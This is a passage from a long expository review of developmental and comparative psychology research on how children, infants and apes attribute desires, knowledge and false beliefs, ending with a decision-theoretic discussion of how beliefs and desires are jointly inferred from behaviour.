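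This is the best evidence for the symmetry view, but the payoff argument behind it has two weaknesses. The argument shows that working out what a competitor wants takes more steps, and children may fail because of those steps even if they have the right concept of desire. It also depends on counting beads instead of wins. Proft and colleagues point out that a competition that someone wins must end in (1;0) or (0;1), just like the boat story.

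A child who considers only what is objectively good may still find the boat story hard, even if she thinks about one character at a time. She must treat the boat's arrival at the tree as good when she thinks about Susi and as bad when she thinks about Tom. If she can switch between these judgments and remember which belongs to whom, she is already doing much of what, according to the symmetry view, she can't do.

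### Saying what an opponent wants and acting on it

Proft and colleagues compared what children said about a game with how they played it, to find out whether children understand more about their opponents than they show when they play. Eighty-one three-year-olds played against Sticky, a friendly monster who ate the stickers he won. Each player needed two blocks as stepping stones to cross a painted river, and whoever crossed first won a sticker.

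The blocks lay in bowls on two trays, and an arrow on a spinning wheel pointed to the tray that the players would empty. For about half the children, one tray held a block for the child and the other held a block for Sticky, so the payoffs were (1;0) and (0;1). For the rest, one tray held a block for the child alone and the other held a block for each player, so the payoffs were (1;0) and (1;1).

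In two of the four games, the experimenter asked which tray the child and Sticky each wanted the arrow to point to. After the spin, the experimenter asked whether each was happy or sad. In the other two games, the child chose the tray.

Sixty children failed at least one of two false-belief stories. Converting their average scores into percentages gives these results:

| What the child had to do | Guessing | (1;0) or (0;1) | (1;0) or (1;1) |
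|---|---|---|---|
| Say what both players wanted | 25% | 56% | 40% |
| Say how both players felt | 25% | 35% | 26% |
| Choose the tray that helped only the child | 50% | 68% | 40% |

The children did better than chance at saying what both players wanted, even in the competitive version. But they did not reliably choose the competitive option themselves, and their answers about emotions were no better than chance in either version. This fits the idea that the children in the bead game understood more than their moves showed.

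Proft and colleagues write that these children mostly attributed desires correctly in the competitive version, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 40%. However, the scoring was strict. A child got credit only if she said that she herself wanted the tray with a single block. The experimenters marked her wrong if she was happy for both players to move ahead, even if she knew exactly what Sticky wanted.

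Many children may have felt this way. Even two-year-olds tend to choose (1;1) over (1;0) when the other person has asked for a share. The experimenters also asked their questions while each player still needed two blocks, so a child could let Sticky move ahead and still win. This may be why children did much worse than chance on the emotion questions asked after both players had received a block. The experimenters counted "sad" as the correct answer, though the child had just moved ahead and lost nothing.

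Therefore, 40% is probably too low a measure of how well the children understood Sticky. But the game is also a weaker test of the symmetry view, because a child who doesn't mind Sticky moving ahead has no desire that conflicts with his.

Proft and colleagues also failed to find the link between desires and false beliefs that the symmetry view predicts. After they controlled for age, false-belief scores did not reliably correlate with any of their three measures, including the choice of tray. They could easily have missed a modest link, since each measure was based on two games and the children were all within a year of each other in age.

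*Competition in Early Childhood*, a 2026 systematic review, suggests another explanation for the link in the bead game. Understanding false beliefs may simply make children more cunning competitors. Across the studies it covers, children who understood false beliefs were more likely to poach and to lie to opponents, and were better at understanding sabotage. The review also reports that younger four-year-olds used their theory of mind more successfully when cooperating than when competing. If so, competitive games will tend to underestimate what young children understand about desires.

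### Wanting something bad

Wicked desires provide a test that does not depend on competition. In studies from 1984 and 1996, Nicola Yuill and colleagues asked children how a character would feel after doing something bad that he had wanted to do, such as pushing someone off a swing. Until about four, children said he would feel bad. After that they said he would be happy, and from about ten they added that he would also feel some remorse.

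The symmetry view predicts this, but Schünemann and colleagues argue that questions about emotions are too demanding. The child has to identify the desire, notice that the character has fulfilled it and infer how he feels, while also thinking about a victim who is hurt. "Happy" may not even be the right answer, because most adults would expect mixed feelings.

They therefore asked about the desire itself. They tested 61 German children aged 31 to 58 months with three puppets. Frog left a box of treasured things he had made. The experimenter took them out one at a time, and Tom, a boy, said what Monkey should do with each. Two of his desires were wicked, such as "Monkey should tear the painting," and two were neutral, such as "Monkey should hang the necklace on the stand."

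Monkey always did something else, such as putting the painting on a shelf. A screen kept Tom from seeing this, so children had no reason to think he had changed his mind. The experimenter then asked what Tom had wanted Monkey to do and what Monkey had actually done. If a child got Monkey's action wrong, the researchers left that trial out.

They divided the children at the median age, about three years and five months. The results for the 31 younger children were:

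| | Failed false belief | Passed false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Passed wicked desires | 16 | 5 |
| Failed wicked desires | 9 | 1 |

Sixteen children could say what wicked thing Tom wanted but failed the false-belief task, and only one child showed the opposite pattern. The older children showed no such gap, since most passed both tasks.

On the symmetry view, the neutral desires should also have been easier than the wicked ones. But 21 of the 31 younger children passed the wicked trials and only 14 of 30 passed the neutral ones. Schünemann and colleagues don't know whether this difference is real. A plan to tear up someone's painting may be more memorable than a plan to hang up a necklace.

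The tasks differed in strictness. To pass the false-belief task, a child had to answer two questions correctly. To pass the wicked-desire task, a child had to be right on every trial the researchers kept, which for 14 of the 61 children was only one. This difference may explain some of the 16 cases, but probably not most of them.

### Whether children only repeat what they hear

A more serious worry is that children could answer correctly by repeating Tom's words. He says that Monkey should tear the painting, and a few moments later the correct answer is that he wanted Monkey to tear it.

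Schünemann and colleagues adapted their method from the memory-for-complements task, which psychologists first used to study beliefs. A complement here is the part of a sentence that states what someone says, thinks or wants. In one example, a child hears that a girl believes someone behind a pile of books is reading. The child then learns that the person is really playing cards, and has to say what the girl believed. Children only need to repeat what they were told, yet they usually get it wrong until they are about four. Their scores also correlate strongly with their scores on false-belief tasks.

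The task also works for desires in German, because "want" can take the same kind of clause as "believe". Schünemann and colleagues checked their version with a pilot study in which children had to report beliefs in a similar puppet task. Scores on the pilot correlated strongly with scores on the standard false-belief task. Children evidently don't just repeat what they heard a character say. If they did, even those who failed the false-belief task should have found the pilot easy.

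The pilot addresses only part of the worry, because it tested belief sentences and not desire sentences. When a child hears that someone is reading and then sees him playing cards, what she heard conflicts with what she knows, and she may report what she saw instead. A desire sentence such as "Monkey should tear the painting" makes no claim about the facts. The child can remember it as an instruction that Monkey didn't follow, without considering whether Tom thinks it would be good to tear the painting. Three-year-olds can remember instructions that weren't followed, since they can say what Anna told a boy to do even though he went to sleep instead.

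The scores for wicked and neutral desires were also strongly related, even after the researchers controlled for age, but neither was related to false-belief scores. A single ability to understand desires would explain this, but so would differences in memory for instructions.

Rakoczy's marble game is a better test of conflicting desires because children could not answer by repeating what Rudi said. He said which sticker should go into the book, but not which way the marble should roll. An experimenter could test wicked desires in the same way by setting up the machine so that the marble would ruin Frog's painting if it rolled to the left. Tom would say that the painting should be ruined, and the experimenter would then ask the child which way Tom wanted the marble to roll.

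### Sentences about what someone wants now

Harrigan and colleagues raise a different objection to the boat story. The boat might still go to the house after the wind has blown it to the tree, so Tom's desire need not conflict with the outcome. They therefore tested 44 English-speaking three-year-olds with sentences that could only be about the present, such as "Mom wants Megan to be sitting in the grocery cart right now."

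Each child heard short stories and told a silly puppet whether he had described them correctly. The children were much more likely to accept true sentences than false ones, and it made little difference whether Megan was doing what her mother wanted.

One reviewer of the study noted that children would give the same answers if they took "wants" to mean "tells". Another pointed out that a child could regard both outcomes as good, since staying in the cart would please Megan's mother and going to get cereal would please Megan. The experiment therefore shows that three-year-olds can understand unfulfilled desires, but not that they think of desires as belonging to different points of view.

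In a second experiment, 43 three-year-olds played a card game against a puppet called Froggy. The colour of each card determined whether the child, Froggy, both or neither could stamp their paper. Before each card, another puppet made claims such as "Froggy wants the card to be green!" and "You want the card to be green!" The children judged these claims correctly even when the colour would help only Froggy.

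When asked about the colour that let both players stamp, 30 children usually said that neither they nor Froggy wanted it, while 10 said that both did. The 30 apparently saw the game as a competition in which each player wanted to be the only one to stamp. They seem to have preferred (1;0) to (1;1) and expected Froggy to have the matching preference. According to the payoff argument, this requires them to consider both players' aims.

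But Harrigan and colleagues did not give these children a false-belief task. They also left out ten children who could not learn the rules, and they acknowledge that the rest may have been unusually good at attributing mental states. Many of the children were close to four, so a good number might have passed a false-belief task.

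## Evidence from infants and apes

Nearly all the experiments on conflicting and wicked desires depended on language, because children had to follow a story or a set of rules and then answer questions. Researchers who study infants and apes have to rely on where their subjects look, what they choose and when they point. These methods have produced fairly consistent evidence that infants and apes understand goals, but much less consistent evidence on beliefs. Apes also do surprisingly badly when they have to use what someone else prefers.

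### False beliefs in infancy

In 2005 the psychologists Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon tested whether fifteen-month-olds expect people to act on false beliefs. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes their experiment, in which an actor left a toy in one place and the toy moved to another while she was away. When she came back, the infants looked longer if she searched the toy's new location than if she searched where she had left it. Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that the infants had expected her to search where she believed the toy was.

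If they are right, infants can attribute false beliefs nearly three years before they can answer the question about Maxi. But a long look shows only that something struck the infant as new or surprising, not what she had expected. The infants may simply have linked the actor, the toy and the place where they last saw the two together, and noticed that the place was different.

In 2007 Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra recorded where two-year-olds looked just before an actor reached for an object, which gives a better idea of what the children expected. The actor watched the object go into the left-hand of two boxes. Before she reached for it, the object was moved to the right-hand box and then removed from the scene, so its real location could not attract the children's attention. In one version she saw the move but not the removal, so she should have reached for the right-hand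 box. In the other she saw neither, so she should have reached for the left-hand box. The children looked towards the correct box in both versions.

Other laboratories have struggled to repeat this result. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues report in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action* that these laboratories have generally succeeded when the actor saw the move but not when she missed it, with both adults and children. In some of these studies, people looked mostly at the right-hand box in both versions. The object was last in that box, so anyone who simply looked there would seem to understand the actor's belief when she saw the move and to get it wrong when she missed it.

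In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) followed the original procedure as closely as possible with 160 children aged about two, and two of the original researchers took part. Only about half of the children looked towards where the actor was about to reach, even when they could predict this without considering her beliefs. The test therefore did not reliably prompt children to predict her actions, so it can't show whether they understand false beliefs.

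Tasks that ask children to do something have also given mixed results. *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?* describes an experiment in which children could look, move a mat or answer a question to show where they expected someone to go. They distinguished true from false beliefs more often than they reversed them when looking or moving the mat, but not when answering the question. Still, 24 of the 47 children moved the mat to the box that held the object whether the person's belief was true or false.

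### A larger test with toddlers

ManyBabies 2, a collaboration between dozens of laboratories, aimed to test whether anticipatory looking is a reliable measure. Its members first asked whether toddlers distinguish someone who knows where an object is from someone who does not, which is a simpler question than whether they understand false beliefs. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults.

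Participants watched animations in which one character chased another through a forked tunnel with a box at each exit. In four warm-up films, the runaway hid in one of the boxes and the chaser came out on the same side to find it. In the test film, the runaway hid in one box and then moved to the other. The chaser either saw all this or left before it happened and came back afterwards. The chaser then entered the tunnel, and for four seconds the researchers recorded which exit participants watched.

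Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, includes the full manuscript, and its statistical estimates work out to these shares of looking at the exit near the runaway:

| | Chaser knows where the runaway is | Chaser does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

Adults clearly took account of what the chaser had seen. They even seem to have expected an ignorant chaser to go to the wrong box, much as the children Fabricius tested expected Maxi to get it wrong. But toddlers were more likely to watch the correct exit when the chaser could not have known which one it was, a result that no theory of how children understand knowledge predicts.

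Zimmer, who co-wrote the study, suggests that toddlers may not yet tell knowledge from ignorance, or that they may have understood the films differently than the researchers intended. The chaser was away longer when it was ignorant, and the films were demanding, with a second hiding place to track. The researchers made them this complicated so they could later use the same events to test false beliefs, and they had warned in advance that failure would not prove that toddlers lack the ability.

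The toddlers did anticipate where the chaser would go in the warm-up films, although less so with each film. By this measure, they did better with goals than with knowledge. But other evidence, such as the way two-year-olds help a parent who didn't see where a toy went, suggests that they do understand ignorance. Anticipatory looking may therefore be a poor measure of what they understand. ManyBabies 2 has yet to report a test of false belief.

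### What apes understand about goals and knowledge

In 2008, Call and Tomasello concluded from a variety of experiments that chimpanzees understand goals, perception and knowledge. In one experiment on goals, a person began to pass food to a chimpanzee but did not hand it over. The chimpanzees waited more patiently when the person seemed to be trying and failing than when he was teasing them, although they got no food in either case. Fumihiro Kano and Josep Call later used eye tracking to show that apes, like infants, look ahead to the goal of an action.

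Much of the evidence on whether apes track what others know comes from competition over food. Brian Hare, Call and Tomasello put food where a low-ranking chimpanzee could see it and let her compete for it with a dominant one. She went for the food more often if the dominant chimpanzee had not seen where it was. In a 2008 experiment by Juliane Kaminski, Call and Tomasello, a competitor chose first and the chimpanzee could not see the choice. Chimpanzees tended to give up on the better food if the competitor had seen where it was, since the competitor had probably taken it. But they did not distinguish a competitor who didn't know where the food was from one who was mistaken about where it was.

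Apes also take account of what a partner knows when they cooperate. In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) had three bonobos watch someone hide food under one of three cups. A human partner, who would share the food if he found it, could see the hiding on only some trials. The bonobos pointed to the food on about 20% more trials, and about 1.5 seconds sooner, when he had not seen it hidden. The sample was very small, and all three bonobos were used to working with people. But *Children, chimpanzees, and bonobos adjust the visibility of their actions* (2017) also reports that apes changed how visible their choices were depending on whether they were with a partner or a rival, and did particularly well with partners.

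### What apes make of other tastes

To predict what a rival will take, a chimpanzee must know what the rival has seen and assume something about what the rival wants. In most experiments on knowledge, she could assume that the rival wanted the same food as she did. Steglich-Petersen and Michael argued that this kind of assumption would not help a small child much. It would work far better for apes competing over the same fruit, so apes might learn to track what others know without needing to track what others like.

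An experiment published in 2011 by Martin Schmelz, Call and Tomasello fits this idea. Chimpanzees chose between two places where food might be. When a competitor had already chosen, the chimpanzees avoided the place they otherwise preferred, as though they assumed the competitor would have preferred it too.

To test whether apes understand that tastes differ, researchers need a competitor who likes different food from the ape. David Buttelmann and colleagues came close to this in 2009. An experimenter reacted happily to one food and with disgust to another, then secretly took one of them. The ape could choose which food to search for. Most apes chose the one that had disgusted the experimenter, which was sensible because the other was probably gone.

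Kaminski, Stengelin and colleagues (2024) object in *Understanding others' preferences* that the apes may have reacted to the experimenter's emotional display, such as her high-pitched voice, without working out what she wanted. This would explain the result only if the happy voice put the apes off the food that went with it.

Kaminski and colleagues then ran the most direct comparison so far. They tested 71 children aged 5 to 11 from Germany, Samoa and a Hai||om community in northern Namibia, along with ten chimpanzees, five bonobos, five gorillas and five orangutans. They first identified which foods each participant liked most, least and in between. The children's favourites were usually sweets or chocolate, and their least favourite was dried tomato. The apes preferred banana or pasta to aubergine or radish.

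Each participant then met two adult human competitors on separate days. One repeatedly chose the participant's favourite food, and the other repeatedly chose the one the participant liked least. After six demonstrations, the experimenter hid both foods under cups on a sliding table and put the in-between food under a cup that only the participant could reach. The competitor chose first, behind a screen. A participant who took the competitor's tastes into account should choose the in-between food if the competitor shared her tastes, and try for her favourite if the competitor did not.

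The children broadly did this in all three societies, and the apes did not. The figures show how often participants settled for the in-between food:

| | Competitor has the same tastes | Competitor has opposite tastes |
|---|---|---|
| German children | 80% | 33% |
| Namibian children | 65% | 30% |
| Samoan children | 60% | 18% |
| Bonobos | 30% | 14% |
| Chimpanzees | 4% | 12% |
| Gorillas | 6% | 2% |
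| Orangutans | 0% | 0% |

All four ape species chose their own favourite on most trials, whichever competitor they faced. The bonobos' choices tended in the direction expected if they took the competitor into account, but there were only five bonobos, and some of them seem to have simply preferred the safe option.

Children in both the United States and China understand that people can have different desires before they understand ignorance. If Kaminski and colleagues are right that apes don't understand other individuals' preferences, this order does not hold for apes, which would track what others know but not what they like. Desires would then not always be easier to attribute than knowledge.

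Not knowing that tastes differ would not explain the apes' choices, however. An ape that assumed everyone shared its tastes would have chosen the in-between food with both competitors, as the results from Schmelz's chimpanzees suggest. Instead, the apes acted as if nobody had chosen before them. When the competitor shared their tastes, they pointed to a cup that was by then empty, and they kept doing so over a session of eight such trials. The result therefore doesn't show that differing tastes caused their failure.

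The chimpanzees may have been unable to resist the cup where they had just seen their favourite food. Kaminski and colleagues accept this possibility, since chimpanzees in another study struggled to point to a smaller amount of food to get a larger one. As evidence against it, they cite the 2008 experiment, in which chimpanzees gave up better food that was probably gone. The chimpanzees understood the safe option, because they took it at once in training when they had *seen* the competitor take the favourite. Using human competitors may also have been a problem, because chimpanzees may not treat human tastes as informative, even though they respond to human and chimpanzee rivals in much the same way when what matters is what the rival has seen.

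The children who succeeded were much older than the three-year-olds in the experiments on conflicting desires, so the study doesn't show whether children understand preferences before beliefs. They could also have succeeded by learning, after finding a cup empty, to avoid that choice with that competitor. Kaminski and colleagues write that the competitors showed no emotion towards the food, but their description of the procedure includes smiles and noises of enjoyment, so their criticism of Buttelmann's experiment applies in part to their own.

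*Bonobos assign meaning to food calls based on caller food preferences* (Shorland, Genty and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence on the other side. The researchers used bitter flavouring to train one bonobo to prefer blue food pellets and another to prefer pink ones, and let the rest of the group watch the two choose. The group also learned that blue pellets always came in one trough and pink in another, and that only one trough had food on any given day. The researchers then played recorded food calls from a loudspeaker midway between the troughs. Bonobos favoured one trough when they heard a trained caller, but showed no bias when they heard a third bonobo with no colour preference.

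The listeners had evidently learned something about particular individuals' tastes, while Kaminski's apes gave no sign of doing so. The callers were familiar members of the listeners' own group, not human strangers, and nobody had to give up a favourite food. But a listener could have learned that one voice goes with blue pellets and another with pink, without thinking about what the callers liked.

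### Apes and false beliefs

Apes had repeatedly failed false-belief tests that required them to choose between hiding places. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Krupenye, Kano and colleagues adapted Southgate's looking test for apes. To hold the apes' attention, they filmed fights between a man and someone dressed as King Kong. In one film King Kong hid in one of two haystacks, and in the other he stole a stone and hid it in one of two boxes. As in the test for toddlers, the man missed either the removal alone or both the move and the removal. He then approached midway between the two hiding places, giving no clue about which he would search.

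Forty chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans watched the haystack film. Thirty of them looked at one of the haystacks as the man approached, and 20 of these looked first at the one where he wrongly thought King Kong was. A split of 20 to 10 could easily be chance. Of the 22 apes that looked at the boxes in the other film, 17 looked first at the correct one, which is less likely to be chance. Almost all of these 22 had also seen the haystack film, so the two results come from overlapping groups.

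The apes did about as well when the man had missed the move, the version that laboratories have had most trouble replicating with people. In that version, looking at the last hiding place would have given the wrong answer. Cecilia Heyes suggested that the apes might have been responding to general features of the films that affect attention and memory, not to the man's perspective. Krupenye and colleagues responded by replacing the characters with inanimate shapes, and the apes' looking no longer followed the same pattern.

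In 2020 the psychologists Daniel Horschler, Evan MacLean and Laurie Santos questioned whether such results show that apes and monkeys represent beliefs, given how often these animals have failed other tests. Kano, Call and Krupenye replied that primates do pass when the films show lively social events. This is plausible, since animals bored by a film have no reason to predict what happens next. But it makes the claim harder to test, because anyone can blame a failure on a dull film. Better evidence would come from apes that take another individual's false belief into account when they act. Buttelmann and colleagues reported in 2017 that apes distinguish true from false beliefs when they help someone, but apes have not yet succeeded in the food-choice tasks.

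### The behaviour-rule objection

Krupenye and colleagues concede that their apes could have passed by following a rule that people search for things where they last saw them. The psychologists Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman had already raised this possibility for infants, and others have used it to challenge research on animals in general. The objection is so powerful because nobody can observe a mental state. An ape that attributes one has to infer it from something it can observe, then use it to predict behaviour:

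observed situation → attributed mental state → predicted behaviour

For any such inference, there could be a rule that leads straight from the situation to the behaviour, and an ape that used the rule would make the same prediction. It is easy to find a candidate for each kind of state:

| What the ape might attribute | A rule that gives the same prediction |
|---|---|
| He is trying to give me the food | People who fumble with food usually hand it over |
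| She does not know about the food | Rivals leave food alone if they were not facing it when it appeared |
| He likes tomatoes | Someone who has taken tomatoes before will take them again |
| He thinks the stone is in the left box | People search for things where they last saw them |

The objection therefore applies to findings about goals, knowledge and preferences as much as to findings about beliefs. A sceptic can't use it to dismiss Krupenye's result while accepting that chimpanzees understand what others want. It even applies to the claim that an observer uses the teleological stance to understand goals, since she might expect a familiar movement without judging whether it is efficient. Experiments that change the obstacle so that a new path is needed are more convincing for this reason.

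One reply is that apes would need many separate rules to pass all the tests they have passed, whereas an ability to attribute a few mental states would explain all the results. This has some force, but apes have years to learn how others behave. An experiment in which such rules could not help the subject would provide better evidence. Heyes proposed one in 1998, which researchers call the goggles test. The subject learns from its own experience whether it can see through an unfamiliar object, then has to predict what someone else will do when that object is in front of them.

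Chimpanzees have a mixed record on goggles tests. When begging, they did not prefer a person in a see-through mask to one in an opaque mask. But when competing for food, they chose to steal from behind a screen they had learned was opaque rather than one that looked the same but that they had seen through.

Kano and colleagues combined the goggles test with the false-belief films. They showed 47 apes a barrier covered in white cloth. For 23 apes the cloth was opaque, and for the other 24 it was a mesh they could see through from close up. The two kinds of barrier looked the same from a distance. All the apes then watched the same film, in which King Kong hid an object in one of two boxes and the man ducked behind the barrier. King Kong moved the object to the other box, then took it out and left with it. The man came back and reached between the two boxes.

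If apes use their own experience to judge what the man could see, only those that knew the barrier as opaque should expect him to search the box where he had last seen the object. Kano and colleagues measured this with a score:

(time looking at that box − time looking at the other box) ÷ total time looking at either

An ape that looked at that box for three seconds and at the other for one would score 0.5, and an ape with no expectation should score about zero. Scores were reliably above zero in the opaque group but not in the see-through group. The difference between the groups was significant (*p* = 0.033).

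This is the best evidence yet against the simple rule. Every ape saw the man do the same things, so a rule about where people last looked could not by itself explain why the groups differed. But the evidence is limited. Only 13 apes in the opaque group and 17 in the see-through group looked at either box during the reach, and the groups did not differ in where they looked first, the measure that had given a positive result in 2016. Kano and colleagues point out that total looking time has often given clearer results than first looks in people too.

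Sceptics can also adapt the rule. The apes may have learned only whether the barrier blocks a line of sight, and then applied a rule that people search for things where they last had a clear line of sight to them. Kano and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that an ape would still have to learn how the barrier affects its own seeing and apply this to somebody else, which is more than a rule about how others move. Even then, the apes might be tracking where the man registers the object rather than what he believes. Nobody has yet tested whether they can follow a mistake about identity.

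If a rule is enough to pass these tests, it should also have been enough to pass Kaminski's test of preferences. The apes had watched one competitor take the same food six times in a row, and they could have passed by expecting her to take it again, without considering what she liked. Their failure is therefore poor evidence that apes cannot attribute preferences, because passing the test did not require them to.

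## Whether behaviour alone can separate beliefs from desires

An ape that attributes mental states has to infer them from behaviour, and so does a scientist who attributes them to an ape. Both face the difficulty that Bennett raised about Sarah. Beliefs and desires produce actions together, so an action doesn't reveal either of them separately.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, give the example of Harold, a student who walks across campus to the library and finds it locked. He may want a book and wrongly believe that the library is open. He may be almost sure that it is closed, but need the book badly enough to take the chance. Or he may know that it is closed and have come to return a book through the night drop box. If an observer assumes that Harold had a stronger desire for a book from inside, she can explain the same walk while assuming that he was less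 confident the library would be open.

### The interdependence argument

Davidson (2004) argued in *Problems of Rationality* that an interpreter has to work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings together. He held that people choose one action over another because of how much they value its possible consequences and how likely they think those consequences are. An observer can therefore infer the desire from the choice only by assuming a belief, and the belief only by assuming a desire.

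Asking Harold would not avoid the problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains, an interpreter can't tell what someone's words mean without knowing what he believes, or what he believes without knowing what his words mean. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs fit together and are mostly true. If a speaker keeps making the same sounds when a rabbit is nearby, the interpreter can guess that the sounds are about rabbits and revise the guess as she hears more. More than one interpretation will still fit everything the speaker does. Davidson took talk of beliefs to describe overall patterns in behaviour, so he didn't think this left some hidden fact undiscovered.

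If the interdependence argument is right, nobody can identify a goal without assuming something about what the agent believes. But an observer can make that assumption just by relying on the facts as she knows them, as Bob did with Sally and the cookie jar. The argument therefore doesn't show that understanding goals requires a concept of belief.

### The same choices from different beliefs

Decision theory makes the problem exact. In the standard framework, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* summarises, a utility is a number for how much a person values the outcome of an action in a particular state of the world. To find an action's expected utility, one multiplies its utility in each state by the probability that the person gives to that state, then adds the results:

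expected utility = P(rain) × utility in rain + P(dry) × utility in dry weather

The theory assumes that people choose the action with the highest expected utility. Here are two descriptions of a man who is deciding whether to take an umbrella:

| | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Probability of dry weather | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Utility of taking the umbrella if it rains | 7 | 14 |
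| Utility of taking the umbrella if it stays dry | 7 | 4 |
| Utility of leaving it if it rains | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of leaving it if it stays dry | 14 | 8 |

On the first description, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 7 = 7, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 14 = 5.6. On the second, taking it has 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 4 = 7, and leaving it has 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. The man takes the umbrella either way. He may think rain is likely, or think it unlikely but care much more about what happens to him if it rains.

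The second description halves the probability of rain and doubles every utility in rain. It also multiplies the probability of dry weather by 7/4 and every utility in dry weather by 4/7. Probability times utility stays the same in each state, so the two descriptions predict the same decision in every choice the man could face. The same method works for any new set of probabilities, provided that no possible state drops to zero, by multiplying the utilities in each state by its old probability divided by its new one.

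*Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes two donors to research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. April thinks the research is 10% likely to work and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. Autumn puts the chance at 0.001% and the value of success at 100 trillion lives. Both therefore value the research at a billion lives and make the same decisions about funding it.

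The statistician Leonard Savage showed in the 1950s how to derive a person's probabilities from their choices. He blocked this kind of rescaling by assuming that a consequence has the same utility in every state. Staying dry but having to carry an umbrella is arguably the same consequence in rain and in dry weather. The first description gives it a utility of 7 in both, but the second gives it 14 in rain and 4 in dry weather, so Savage's assumption rules out the second description.

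The assumption lets an observer use bets to measure beliefs. Suppose the man would rather have £10 if it rains than £10 if it stays dry. If £10 is worth the same to him in either case, he must think rain is more likely.

However, the value of money can depend on which outcome occurs. A woman whose husband is gravely ill might bet on his recovery even if she thinks it unlikely, because she would have no use for the winnings if he died. One could reply that winning £100 with her husband alive is a different consequence from winning £100 after his death. But then no single prize is available in both states, and the method needs one to compare how likely she thinks each state is.

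The man's bets cannot show whether the assumption is true of him either. He would still prefer to bet on rain under the second description, because £10 would be worth three and a half times as much to him in rain as in dry weather. The same uncertainty affects explanations of animal behaviour. A squirrel that stores a lot of nuts might expect a hard winter, or it might think a hard winter unlikely but value each nut far more if one comes.

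Many combinations of probability and utility fit the same choices, so it is puzzling that people settle on one. A comment on the post *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* suggests that doing so helps them share information. If two people start with the same probabilities and trust each other, one can tell the other what she now believes without explaining all her evidence. People would then gain from treating their differences, as far as possible, as differences in what they want. This is speculation, but the question matters because people are much readier to call a belief wrong than a desire.

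### Inferring both from a path

A series of actions can reveal more than a single choice. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues showed 16 adults animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visited his campus, which had only two parking spots, so at least one truck was always missing.

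In one scenario, the student could see the Korean truck as he left his office, but a building blocked his view of the far spot. He walked past the Korean truck and round the building, saw the Lebanese truck there, and went back to the Korean one. Participants rated how much he liked each truck. They also rated how likely he had thought it was, before he set out, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. They judged that he liked the Mexican truck best and had wrongly expected to find it there, although it never appeared on the screen.

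One can reach the same conclusion step by step:

1. The student walked past the Korean truck, so he was probably hoping for something better.
2. Once he had seen the Lebanese truck he knew what was in both spots, and he chose the Korean one. He therefore likes Korean food more than Lebanese.
3. He can't have been hoping for the Lebanese truck, which leaves the Mexican one.
4. He would hardly have walked so far unless he thought there was a fair chance of finding it.

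Baker and colleagues built a computer model that considers all the possible combinations of beliefs and desires at once. It assumes that the student notices whatever is in his line of sight, revises his beliefs by the rules of probability, and usually takes the action with the highest expected utility, with a small cost for each step he walks. The model calculates how likely he would be to take the observed path given each combination. It then applies Bayes' rule, which in simplified form is:

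P(beliefs, desires | path) ∝ P(path | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the probability of each combination before the student moved, which Baker and colleagues set roughly equal for all combinations. The model also relies on a version of Savage's assumption, that lunch from a given truck is worth the same to the student wherever the truck has parked.

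The table shows how closely this model and three simpler ones matched people's ratings across 73 scenarios. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no match.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs the student nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Ratings depend only on which way he moves | 0.62 | 0.77 |

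The second model resembles a child who interprets people's actions using only their desires and the facts. It matched the ratings of desires fairly well, even though the student often couldn't see where the trucks were. Adults' judgements about desires evidently depend on what they think the agent believes, as the interdependence argument implies, but an observer who ignores beliefs can still get a good deal right.

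The last model matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model did. However, Baker and colleagues gave it an advantage by fitting ten separate weights to the ratings, and it still missed many of the finer differences between scenarios. Even so, the belief ratings alone are weak evidence that people reason as the full model does, and the better evidence is that one model accounts for both sets of ratings.

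In 2011, Baker and colleagues reported similar correlations of 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs, using 54 scenarios. They linked the difference to the finding that children understand desires before beliefs. When someone wants a drink, her hand moves towards the glass, but no movement shows so directly what she thinks is in it. deAlwis gives a similar explanation of why desires are easier to attribute. But the correlations measure how well the model predicts people's judgements, not how easy or accurate those judgements are. People's ratings of beliefs also varied more with small changes in the layout of the campus, so the model had more to predict.

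People don't have to work out beliefs and desires at the same time to make these judgements. Baker and colleagues point out that an observer could begin with no view about what the student expected, infer his desires from his whole path, and then go back to infer what he must have believed at the start. She would still have to keep track of what he could see in order to infer his desires.

Baker and colleagues excluded five more scenarios from their analysis because no combination of beliefs and desires explained the student's route. He went round one side of the building to check the far spot when the other side would have been quicker. Participants still rated these scenarios, just as people in ordinary life still attribute beliefs and desires to somebody who acts unwisely.

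### Agents who may be irrational

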